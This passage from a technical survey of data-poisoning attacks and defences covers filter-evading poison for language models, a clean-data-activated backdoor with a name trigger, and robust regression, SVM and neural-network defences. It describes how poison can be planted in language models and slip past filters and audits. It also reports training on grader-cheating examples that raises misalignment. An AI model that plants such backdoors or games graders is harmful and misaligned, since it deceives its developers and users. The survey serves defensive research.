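| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
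| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing more than halved the rate in four of the eight cases, although *Phantom Transfer* calls the reductions marginal. Paraphrasing also raised the rate in one case, and most of the models still clearly preferred the target, so a defender could not rely on it alone.

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE also failed to stop the attack on GPT-4.1 Mini. With SPECTRE, for instance, the model still named Reagan 82% of the time. A classifier trained on examples of the poison did better, eliminating the preference for Stalin but not the other three.

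These results are weaker evidence against filters that look for a suspicious minority than they may seem. By default, the training sets were 100% poisoned, so the poison had no clean examples to stand out from. The representations also came from a separate model for comparing sentences, whereas Chen, Tran and their colleagues used a network trained on the poisoned data. But a backdoor version of the attack, in which half the data was clean, also survived paraphrasing and the fully informed judge.

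The attack may be less of a threat when poison is scarce because its success, unlike that of Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, depended on the poison's share of the data. The data consisted of short answers, so the results may not extend to tasks that need long ones. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison. They recommend auditing the finished model as well as filtering the data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic likewise showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

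### When clean data makes poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poison with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. Defenders who test a batch of data in isolation can therefore miss poison, because the batch may have a different effect in the full training set.

Their simplest experiment used handwritten digits. The poison consisted of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the trained network classified only 9.8% of them as sevens. When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

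In the original data, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 had the patch and the label "7". The network could fit those labels from the digits' shapes and largely ignore the patch. With clean images of 0 to 4 also in the data, shape alone no longer determined the label, so the network had to use the patch.

The effect was larger in Qwen3-8B, a language model that the researchers tried to train to answer in German whenever the user was called Michael. It never did so after training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the control prompts. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

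Clarke and colleagues explain the results with a simple regression model. The share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same task. The constants were chosen for illustration, so the close match with the experiment is not strong evidence. The formula also does not explain why a different model, Gemma-3, learned the backdoor from poison alone once it had about 50,000 examples.

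The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading test, under a system prompt that asked it to do whatever would pass. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so a routine safety test could miss the change.

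An auditor who trains a test model on one supplier's data could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful in the final mixture. Testing the mixture would be safer, but the test inputs would still have to include the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing or standardising anything in the text that identifies its source, such as a distinctive template, since it could act as a trigger. Apart from the digit classifier, they experimented only with fine-tuning two small language models, so it is not known whether the effect also occurs in pretraining or in larger models.

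## Robust fitting of regressions, support vector machines and other non-neural models

Filters miss some poison, so a defender may also want a learning algorithm that limits the effect of the rest. Non-neural models are easier to protect this way than neural networks. Their features are fixed, so poison can change how much weight a model gives to a feature but not what the feature measures. Many also have a convex loss, for which every local minimum is global, so a defender who removes an example and retrains can attribute the change in the model to that example. Statisticians have also worked out how much bad data many simple estimators can tolerate.

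### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. In the earlier spam-filter example, a poisoned count of 27 moved the average of 1, 2, 2 and 3 from 2 to 7. A count of one million would have moved it to about 200,000. The median is 2 in all three cases.

An attacker can move the mean of n values as far as they like by corrupting one of them. Its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted values that can do this, is 1/n, which approaches zero as the data set grows. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. For example, if an attacker adds three values of one million to four clean values, the largest of which is 3, the median is 3. Adding a fourth raises it to about 500,000.

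A model fitted with a high breakdown point can still suffer serious, though not unlimited, damage. Features usually have a natural range, so an attacker can rarely submit values far outside it anyway, and a small shift in each of many parameters may be enough to spoil the model.

### Linear regression and TRIM

A linear regression predicts a number y from features x as w · x + b. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the sum of the squared residuals, the gaps between predicted and recorded values. Squaring gives large residuals so much influence that an attacker can move the line any distance with one extreme example. Ordinary regression therefore has a breakdown point of 1/n, as the mean does. The Huber loss, a standard remedy from the 1960s, squares small residuals but grows only in proportion to large ones. This limits the influence of an extreme y, but an example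 with extreme features can still tilt the line.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a method called TRIM, which ignores the worst-fitting examples altogether. Suppose the defender has N examples and believes that p of them are poisoned, which leaves n = N − p:

1. Choose n examples at random and fit the regression to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all N examples under that fit.
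3. Keep the n examples with the smallest squared residuals and refit the regression to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

Suppose a training set has five clean points on the line y = x, from (1, 1) to (5, 5), and one poisoned point at (6, 0). A regression on all six gives y = 0.14x + 2, which is almost flat. TRIM, with the number of poisoned points set to one, fits five points at a time. The table shows the size of each residual after the first fit, for two possible random choices of the initial five points.

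| Point | First fit leaves out (2, 2) | First fit leaves out (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| (2, 2) | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| (3, 3) | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| (4, 4) | 1.38 | 2.11 |
| (5, 5) | 2.27 | 3.24 |
| Poison (6, 0) | 2.84 | 1.62 |

In the first case the poison has the largest residual. TRIM drops it, refits to the five clean points and recovers y = x. The poison still has the largest residual, 6 against 0 for all the others, so the procedure stops. In the second case the clean point (5, 5) has the largest residual, so TRIM leaves it out again and stops at the line y = 2.43 − 0.14x, whose slope has the wrong sign.

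The second result is possible because choosing which examples to ignore makes the problem non-convex. Jagielski and colleagues proved that TRIM always stops, but it may stop at a local minimum. In this example, a defender could start from several random subsets and keep the fit with the lowest loss. The squared residuals of the five retained points sum to 0 for the correct line and 9.7 for the wrong one.

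They also proved a bound for the best possible choice of subset. If α is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, then for regression without a penalty on large weights,

mean squared error on at least (1 − α)n clean examples ≤ 1/(1 − α) · (mean squared error of a regression trained only on clean data)

With 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the error on at least 80 of those 100 is at most 1.25 times what clean training would give. This bound holds for any distribution of clean data, but it does not cover the other 20 clean examples, and it assumes that TRIM finds the best subset, which it may not.

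The experiments used 1,400 records from each of three data sets, on house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Poison made up between 4% and 20% of the training set. The strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by up to 156. With TRIM, the error was within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data on all three data sets, for both ridge regression and LASSO, two common variants of linear regression that penalise large weights.

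Older methods did much worse than TRIM. On house prices, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60. RANSAC, which fits models to many random subsets and looks for one that fits most of the data, reduced this to 4.7 times the clean error. Compared with using no defence, the Huber loss more than tripled the error and RONI increased it by 18%. TRIM was also the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data, while RONI took 15.7 seconds.

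### When the defender guesses the poison fraction wrongly

In those experiments TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured the effect of a wrong guess by poisoning three data sets at a rate of 4% and running TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed clean examples that the model needed.

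The Flip attack copies real examples and moves each copy's y to the opposite end of its permitted range. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median error of seven kinds of model from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about a fifth. The data came from 59 contributors, who supplied 1.7% each on average, so one dishonest contributor could have done roughly this much damage.

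Their remedy, iTrim, estimates the poison fraction from the training loss:

1. Run TRIM with a series of guesses, starting at zero.
2. Record the training loss after each run.
3. Choose the first guess at which the loss has almost stopped falling.

The loss falls steeply while TRIM removes poisoned examples with very large residuals, then levels off once only clean examples remain. On the warfarin data, iTrim brought the median error back to 8.51. In a test on 26 data sets, TRIM used 14% as its estimate of the share of poisoned examples, while iTrim used 14% as an upper limit. iTrim did consistently better, especially when the true share was much lower.

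The Huber loss needed no guess and was hardly affected by Flip, with an error of 8.46 on the poisoned warfarin data and 8.40 on the clean data. But it had made the results worse in Jagielski and colleagues' tests, where the attack optimised the features as well as y. That a defence works against extreme values of y is therefore only weak evidence that it will work against a better-planned attack.

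The two versions of TRIM are also classified differently. Jagielski and colleagues' version is a model-side defence because it returns a fitted model. Müller and colleagues' version is a data-side defence because it returns the retained examples, which anyone could then use for ordinary training.

### Poison that stays close to the line

TRIM and iTrim both rely on poison having large residuals. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that gives up some damage to avoid this. The attacker chooses poison to maximise

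t · (error on validation data) − (1 − t) · (risk of detection)

The attacker cares only about damage when t = 1 and mostly about stealth when t = 0.1. The risk term is lowest for poison that lies about one standard deviation above or below the clean regression line, where many genuine examples also lie.

The researchers tested TRIM, the Huber loss and Sever on four data sets. With t = 0.1, most of these defences produced a worse model than no defence, because they discarded or discounted clean examples and kept the poison. The attack was not tailored to any of them. Even with t = 1, some of the defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the training set.

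Large amounts of poison pull the regression line towards themselves. Clean examples can then have larger residuals than poisoned ones, so TRIM removes the wrong examples. In an artificial data set, this began at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the correct number of poisoned examples. Stealthier attacks, which use smaller values of t, caused less error in the undefended model. A filter that stops the most damaging attack can still do harm against a weaker one.

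The researchers proposed a filter called BayesClean that does not need to know the poison fraction. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance as well as a value:

variance at x = estimated noise in the data + uncertainty about the weights at x

BayesClean rejects examples that lie too many standard deviations from the prediction. It does not have to remove a fixed number of examples, and poison that disagrees with the clean data widens the accepted band by increasing the estimated noise. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, and about as well as them when the share of poison was low. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could try to place poison just inside the band, because the multiples of the standard deviation are set in advance.

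### Flipped labels and support vector machines

A support vector machine bases its boundary on relatively few examples, called support vectors. These lie at the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. In the linear case, the weights are

w = Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, with 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ C

Here the label yᵢ is +1 or −1, aᵢ is the influence of example i, and the defender sets the limit C. Examples on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin have aᵢ = 0, so the model can depend on only a few examples. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* identifies this dependence as a security risk when an attacker can change labels.

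Flipping a label far from the margin usually matters more than flipping one near it, although a flip near the margin does reverse the contribution of an example that was already helping to determine the boundary. If C = 1, for example, a correctly labelled example at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary might have full influence, while one at a distance of 6 has none. Before the other examples adjust, flipping the first changes its contribution across the boundary from +0.5 to −0.5, a change of 1. Flipping the second gives it full influence on the wrong side, a change of 6.

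Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared five ways of choosing which labels to flip on six data sets, averaging the error over flip rates from 0% to 30%. Flipping the labels of the examples nearest the margin did the least harm on four of the data sets, while random flips did less harm on the other two. On Splice, a set of DNA sequences, the average error was 22.8% when they flipped the nearest examples and 31.6% when they flipped the furthest.

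#### Correcting the kernel for label noise

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, proposed training the classifier as though some labels were wrong. A support vector machine compares examples through a kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ), a measure of similarity, and its training objective contains a term for every pair:

aᵢaⱼ · yᵢyⱼ · K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If each label flips independently with probability μ, the expected value of the product yᵢyⱼ for two different examples is multiplied by (1 − 2μ)². With μ = 0.15, this reduces the terms for different examples to 49% of their original size. Each example's own term, which contains aᵢ², is unchanged because a label multiplied by itself is always 1. Large values of aᵢ are therefore penalised relatively more, and training spreads influence over more examples.

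Ramirez and colleagues report signs that the method improves robustness. But when Weerasinghe and colleagues set μ to 0.15 and tested five attacks on six data sets, the corrected classifier had a higher average error than an ordinary support vector machine in 24 of 30 comparisons. A likely reason is that an attacker does not flip labels independently. Spreading influence evenly also gives more of it to examples the attacker has chosen carefully.

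#### Weighting examples by their neighbourhoods

K-LID-SVM, Weerasinghe and colleagues' own defence, reduces the influence of suspicious examples instead. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from an example to its k nearest neighbours, and r_max is the largest of them, the estimate is

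LID = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / r_max)]

Suppose someone flips the label of a spam message to "legitimate". Its nearest spam neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives an LID of 1.7. Its nearest legitimate neighbours are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, which gives an LID of 8.5. K-LID-SVM divides the LID among examples with the same label by the LID among examples with the other label. The flipped message therefore scores 8.5/1.7 = 5. With its correct label, it would have scored 1.7/8.5 = 0.2.

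The K stands for kernel, because the method converts the kernel's similarities into distances. This helps when the two classes overlap in the original features but separate in the space the kernel creates. The training then works as follows:

1. Estimate how the scores of clean and attacked examples are distributed.
2. For each example, compare how likely its score is under the two distributions.
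3. Convert the result into a weight βᵢ between 0.1 and 1, with lower weights for suspicious examples.
4. Train the support vector machine with C replaced by Cβᵢ, so that an example with a weight of 0.1 can have at most a tenth of the usual influence.

The table gives average error rates under an attack that chooses flips to tilt the boundary as far as possible. The least-squares version is an older variant that spreads influence over all the examples, as the kernel correction does.

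| Data set | No defence | Kernel correction | Least squares | K-LID-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.1% | 17.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |
| Acoustic | 43.9% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 40.7% |
| Ijcnn1 | 32.6% | 36.5% | 26.0% | 27.1% |
| Seismic | 33.9% | 46.2% | 31.9% | 30.3% |
| Splice | 30.5% | 43.3% | 30.6% | 26.6% |
| OMNeT (simulated radio traffic) | 42.8% | 33.4% | 22.8% | 37.7% |

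K-LID-SVM had a lower average error than the undefended classifier in all 30 comparisons, though the improvement was often small and the least-squares version had a lower error than K-LID-SVM in eight. Weerasinghe and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped and used this to estimate the two distributions. A real defender would have to simulate an attack or ask an expert to check some of the labels, and the weights would be less accurate if the actual attack differed from the simulated one. The method was also less effective at a flip rate of 30%, when flipped examples had many flipped neighbours and the two distributions overlapped.

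### Principal component analysis and ANTIDOTE

Robust estimators can also protect models that learn without labels. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data varies most. A network operator can apply it to the traffic on many links at once, treat the main directions as normal behaviour and raise an alarm when traffic departs from them. An attacker who plans to flood the network can add bursts of meaningless traffic during training. The bursts increase the variance in the direction of the planned attack until it becomes one of the main directions and so counts as normal.

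*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaced PCA with a version that looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. The median absolute deviation is the median of the values' distances from their own median. The table compares the two measures for five readings in a direction of ordinary variation and five in the direction the attacker wants to hide.

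| Readings | Variance | Median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation: 1, 4, 10, 16, 19 | 46.8 | 6 |
| Attacker's direction, clean: 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Attacker's direction, one burst: 8, 9, 10, 11, 40 | 149.8 | 1 |

One burst is enough to give the attacker's direction the highest variance, but it does not change the median absolute deviation. This measure has a breakdown point of 50%, so an attacker would have to alter about half the readings to control it completely.

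In the researchers' tests, the poisoned PCA detector could no longer detect the later flood effectively. The robust detector performed much better and gave significantly fewer false alarms under poisoning. It needs neither a trusted clean set nor an estimate of the poison fraction, so it requires less of the defender than TRIM or K-LID-SVM. But it protects only one kind of detector, and a defender with a different model would need another robust estimator.

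### Sever and other losses

Sever is more general because it needs only the gradient of each example's loss. It works with squared loss for regression, with the hinge loss that support vector machines use, and with logistic loss. After each fit it scores example i by

τᵢ = ((gradientᵢ − average gradient) · v)²

where v is the direction in which the gradients vary most. This is the spectral-signature score with gradients in place of a network's representations.

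In the six-point regression, the gradient of a point's loss is its residual multiplied by (x, 1). After a fit to all six points, the poison at (6, 0) and the clean point (5, 5) have fairly close residuals of 2.9 and 2.3, but their Sever scores are 302 and 136. The gap is wider because the poison's score reflects both its poor fit and its position at the end of the line, where it has the most leverage.

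Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if the gradients of clean examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, Sever reaches parameters at which the gradient of the true loss is at most proportional to σ√ε, plus a small allowance for imperfect training. This limit does not grow with the number of features, unlike the damage that poison can do after filtering by distance from a centroid. For a convex loss, a small gradient means that the model is close to the best one. For other losses, the parameters may still be a poor local solution.

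The experiments also show why Sever has to filter more than once. Under the hinge loss, an example that the model classifies correctly and outside the margin has a gradient of zero. Poisoned examples can therefore go undetected while other poison holds the boundary in a position that keeps their gradients at zero. In tests on the Enron spam classifier with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, two rounds of filtering kept the error below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, but it reached 13.5% for the worst. Removing the first group of poisoned examples moved the boundary and made the others detectable. A third round reduced the error for the six difficult attacks to 7.4% or less.

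The researchers also selected the attack settings that did most damage to Sever itself. On artificial data with up to 3% poison, the highest error was 9.05%, compared with 5.8% on clean data. This partly meets the test that Koh and colleagues had asked for, but choosing the worst of 56 variants of an existing attack is a weaker test than designing a new one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' later success against Sever is consistent with the theory. Poison that stays within the ordinary scatter of the data has gradients much like those of noisy clean examples, and these small gradients add up when there is enough poison.

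### Decision trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a message contains more than five suspicious words. Counts of 27 and one million both pass that test, so an extreme feature value has no more influence than a moderately high one. Trees are more vulnerable to wrong labels. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which predicts the most common label among the training examples that reach it. If a leaf holds eight legitimate messages and two spam messages, an attacker can change its prediction by adding seven messages labelled "spam" to it, assuming the tests stay the same. With 80 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages in the leaf, the attacker would have to add 61.

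Requiring each leaf of a decision tree to hold more training examples makes an attack harder, although it also prevents the tree from learning rare but genuine patterns. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions, which dilutes the effect of a few bad examples. It gives less protection against a consistent attack, because if 5% of the training set is poisoned, each tree's sample will also be 5% poisoned on average.

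Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A wrongly labelled example counts as an error for as long as the model predicts its true class, so boosting keeps fitting later trees to it. The loss function determines how much weight the example gets. Let m be the model's score for an example, positive when it agrees with the recorded label. The exponential loss in AdaBoost, an early boosting method, gives the example a weight of e^(−m), which is about 20 when m = −3. The logistic loss gives it a weight of 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.95 for the same m and never exceeds 1. Choosing the logistic loss, using shallow trees and stopping early should all limit the effect of false labels. These precautions are established for accidental errors, but there is little evidence on how they perform against a deliberate attack.

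Recent work on tabular data, where these models are still widely used, has measured attacks more than defences. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested XGBoost, a popular boosting program, on 24 classification data sets. It also tested TabICL, a pretrained neural network that takes the labelled table as part of its input and predicts new rows without further training.

| Training data | XGBoost accuracy | TabICL accuracy |
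|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.2% | 88.8% |
| Hub poisoning | 81.4% | 85.5% |
| Boundary poisoning | 84.0% | 87.7% |

XGBoost lost 4.8 and 2.2 percentage points, and TabICL lost 3.3 and 1.1. These losses are modest compared with those that optimised poison caused in undefended regressions, but the attacks and data differed, so it is unsafe to conclude that trees are inherently more robust.

Backdoors are a more serious problem for trees. Pleiter and colleagues planted strong backdoors in XGBoost, including one that left every label correct (*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). If the poisoned rows share an unusual value in one column, a single split can send them all to their own leaf and leave predictions for other rows nearly unchanged. A larger minimum leaf size would prevent this only if the attacker had fewer poisoned rows than the minimum.

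Researchers have studied robust training much less for trees than for regression. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, compares two attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, but tests no defences. For now, the evidence for protecting boosted trees by controlling the training data, or by training separate trees on separate parts of it and combining their predictions by vote, is better than the evidence for any change to the boosting algorithm.

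## Changing how a neural network is trained

The methods that protect regressions and support vector machines rely on features that stay the same whatever the attacker does, but a neural network learns its features from the training data, including the poisoned examples. If every training photograph with a yellow sticker has the label "speed limit", a traffic-sign classifier will learn to detect stickers because that helps it fit the labels. It has enough parameters to do this and still learn what ordinary signs look like, so its accuracy on clean images barely changes.

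TRIM and other trimmed losses ignore the worst-fitting examples, which works less well for neural networks than for linear regression. In linear regression, extreme poison keeps a large residual because a straight line cannot pass through both the poison and the clean points. A neural network can fit both, and it often fits the poison first. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks that each poisoned 10% of the images. In six of the nine, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell much more slowly. At that point, a trimmed loss would mostly have discarded difficult clean images and kept the poison.

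Deleting poison after training has begun also achieves less for a neural network than for a support vector machine. Refitting a support vector machine after removing all the poison gives the model that clean data would have produced, but a network tends to keep what it has already learned. Li and colleagues removed the most suspicious 20% of images from a poisoned training set and fine-tuned all the layers of the backdoored network, and the backdoor still worked 99.1% of the time. Retraining from scratch without those images reduced the backdoor's success rate to 11.2%.

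### Unlearning what the network learns too fast

Anti-backdoor learning uses the speed at which a network learns a backdoor to find some of the poison. The defender needs control of training but no trusted clean set and no estimate of the poison fraction. Li and colleagues used the same settings in their main tests:

1. Train on all the data for 20 passes with the loss sign(loss − γ) · loss, where γ is 0.5. This lowers an example's loss while it is above 0.5 and raises it again if it falls below.
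2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train for another 80 passes, minimising (average loss on the remaining examples) − (average loss on the isolated examples).

The threshold in step 1 keeps the loss on clean images from getting very low, while the loss on many poisoned images drops so quickly that it still falls below 0.5. Without the threshold, easy clean images would soon have a very low loss too, and the ranking in step 2 would mix them with the poisoned ones. The minus sign in step 3 trains the network to stop predicting the isolated examples' labels, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class.

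In CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set is 500 images. The attacker had poisoned 5,000, so at least 4,500 poisoned images remained in ordinary training. The method can still work because the network learns the same link from all the poisoned images, so unlearning it on a few hundred weakens it for the rest.

The average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. The average fell from 99.4% to 7.3% on traffic signs and from 99.6% to 6.0% on a subset of ImageNet. When the training data was clean, so that the network unlearned 500 harmless images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%. Data augmentation may explain part of the improvement. The researchers left it out when they trained the undefended networks, because it weakens backdoors, but used random crops, flips and erased patches when they trained the defended ones.

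The method did worst against triggers that resemble natural variation. One attack, which overlays a faint second image on the whole photograph, still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time. Another, which uses combinations of ordinary features as its trigger, succeeded 29.8% of the time. The method also failed against two of four attacks when 70% of the training set was poisoned, with each succeeding more than 60% of the time.

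An attacker who knows about the defence could look for a trigger that the network learns slowly. Li and colleagues argue that such a trigger would make a weaker backdoor or require more poison. Two of the ten attacks they tested did slow the learning somewhat, and the defence still cut their success rates to below 0.1%. But none of the ten was designed to beat this defence, so the argument remains largely untested.

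### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. It means that adding, removing or changing any one record has little effect on which model the procedure is likely to produce. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose records are in the data, but it also limits what a poisoned record can do. The usual way to train a network with this property is as follows:

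1. Take a small batch of examples and calculate the gradient of the loss for each one.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. This is called clipping.
3. Average the gradients and add random noise.
4. Update the parameters and move on to the next batch.

Suppose four clean examples each have a gradient of 1 for some parameter and a poisoned one has a gradient of −20. The plain average is −3.2, so the poisoned example reverses the update. If the size of each gradient is limited to 1, the average is 0.6. The noise then makes it hard to tell from the trained model whether the poisoned example was in the batch.

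The privacy parameter, written ε′ here to distinguish it from the poison fraction ε, measures how strong this protection is. If two training sets D and D′ differ in one record, then for every set S of possible models,

probability that D gives a model in S ≤ e^ε′ · probability that D′ gives a model in S

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a guarantee against poisoning. They give each possible model a cost, which is lower the closer the model comes to what the attacker wants. An attacker who changes k records can be thought of as changing one record k times, so the factor e^ε′ applies k times. If costs are never negative,

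expected cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε′) · expected cost on clean data

With ε′ = 1 and k = 3, the attacker can reduce the expected cost by a factor of at most e³, or about 20. Souly and colleagues' attack on language models used 250 documents. With k = 250, the maximum factor is e²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸, which is too large to rule out anything of practical interest. To keep the maximum at 20 for 250 records, the defender would need ε′ = 0.012, which would take far more noise.

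By the same reasoning, the attacker's chance of success is at most e^(kε′) times what it would be on clean data. If a clean model would misclassify the target 1% of the time, three poisoned records can raise this to at most 20%. With five records, the limit is 148%, so it no longer restricts the attacker.

Networks usually get a weaker version of the guarantee, because training with Gaussian noise allows a small extra probability, δ, that the inequality does not cover. An attacker may then be able to reduce the cost to zero. For example, Ma and colleagues' formula gives a lower limit of zero once the attacker controls 13 records, if costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected cost on clean data is 0.99, ε′ is 1 and δ is 0.00001.

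Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private versions of logistic and ridge regression, and did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Altering 10 of 317 training points had little effect, but altering 100 of 1,598 records in a wine data set moved a poor wine's predicted quality towards the attacker's target. They could not tell whether the damage fell short of the bound because differential privacy protects better than the bound suggests or because stronger attacks are possible. They did not test neural networks.

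Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested gradient clipping and noise against a clean-label attack called gradient matching. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the network in nearly the same way as training on the target image with the wrong label. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against ordinary training. A little noise lowered this only to 77%. Five times as much noise lowered it to 1%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 92.1% to 81.6%. An attacker who designed the poison with the clipping and noise in mind still succeeded 40% of the time.

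Differential privacy can also fail completely against a backdoor. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues tested this in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), with an attacker who added a small Firefox logo to 5% of the training images as the trigger. The backdoor worked 79.7% of the time after ordinary training and 94.4% after differentially private training, which also cut accuracy from 91.7% to 69.2%. Clipping limits each image's influence, but the 2,500 images with the logo all push the network in the same direction.

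### Strong data augmentation

Borgnia and colleagues also tested four kinds of data augmentation, which alter the training images on each pass:

- Mixup blends whole images and their labels.
- Cutout erases a random patch.
- CutMix replaces a random patch with part of another image and mixes the labels in proportion to the area.
- MaxUp makes several altered versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

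These methods need no trusted data and only a small change to the training program.

The choice of augmentation greatly affects how well a backdoor works. In one experiment, researchers put a patch of 4 × 4 pixels on every training image in one class. The backdoor worked 100% of the time both without a defence and with mixup, but 36% of the time with CutMix. Mixup only fades the patch, so the network can still associate it with the class, whereas CutMix often cuts through the patch or covers it. CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%, because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise the class. When only 10% of the class had the patch, the backdoor worked 57% of the time without a defence, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix.

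The table shows the results against gradient matching. The adaptive attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's network.

| Augmentation | Success of basic attack | Success of adaptive attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
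| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

An adaptive attacker still succeeded at least 60% of the time against the augmentations that barely reduced accuracy. MaxUp defended much better but reduced accuracy by six percentage points, so the paper's title understates the trade-off. The lower success rate for the adaptive attack on CutMix may be due to chance, since each rate comes from about 20 runs. It may also reflect a real advantage of CutMix, because an attacker who knows it is being used still cannot predict where the cut will fall.

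### Training against simulated poison

Instead of altering images at random, a defender can attack the network during training and teach it to resist. Adversarial training already does this for attacks on finished models, by training a network on doctored inputs with their correct labels. Geiping and colleagues adapted it to poisoning. For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into images that will act as poison and images that will act as targets. In the main tests, each image had a 75% chance of being in the poison group.
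2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. Run a few steps of a known attack, which makes faint changes to the poison group so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train the network on the altered poison group and the unaltered targets, all with their original labels.

The simulated attack can be brief because the defender has the network itself, whereas a real attacker has to prepare poison on a substitute network. Geiping and colleagues used 5 steps, compared with 250 in the original gradient-matching attack.

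The table shows how often five attacks succeeded, one of them in two settings. Where possible, the researchers made the attacks adaptive by letting the attacker prepare the poison on a network trained with the same defence.

| Attack | What the defender trains | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
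| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, from a pretrained one | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 56% | 25% | 3% |

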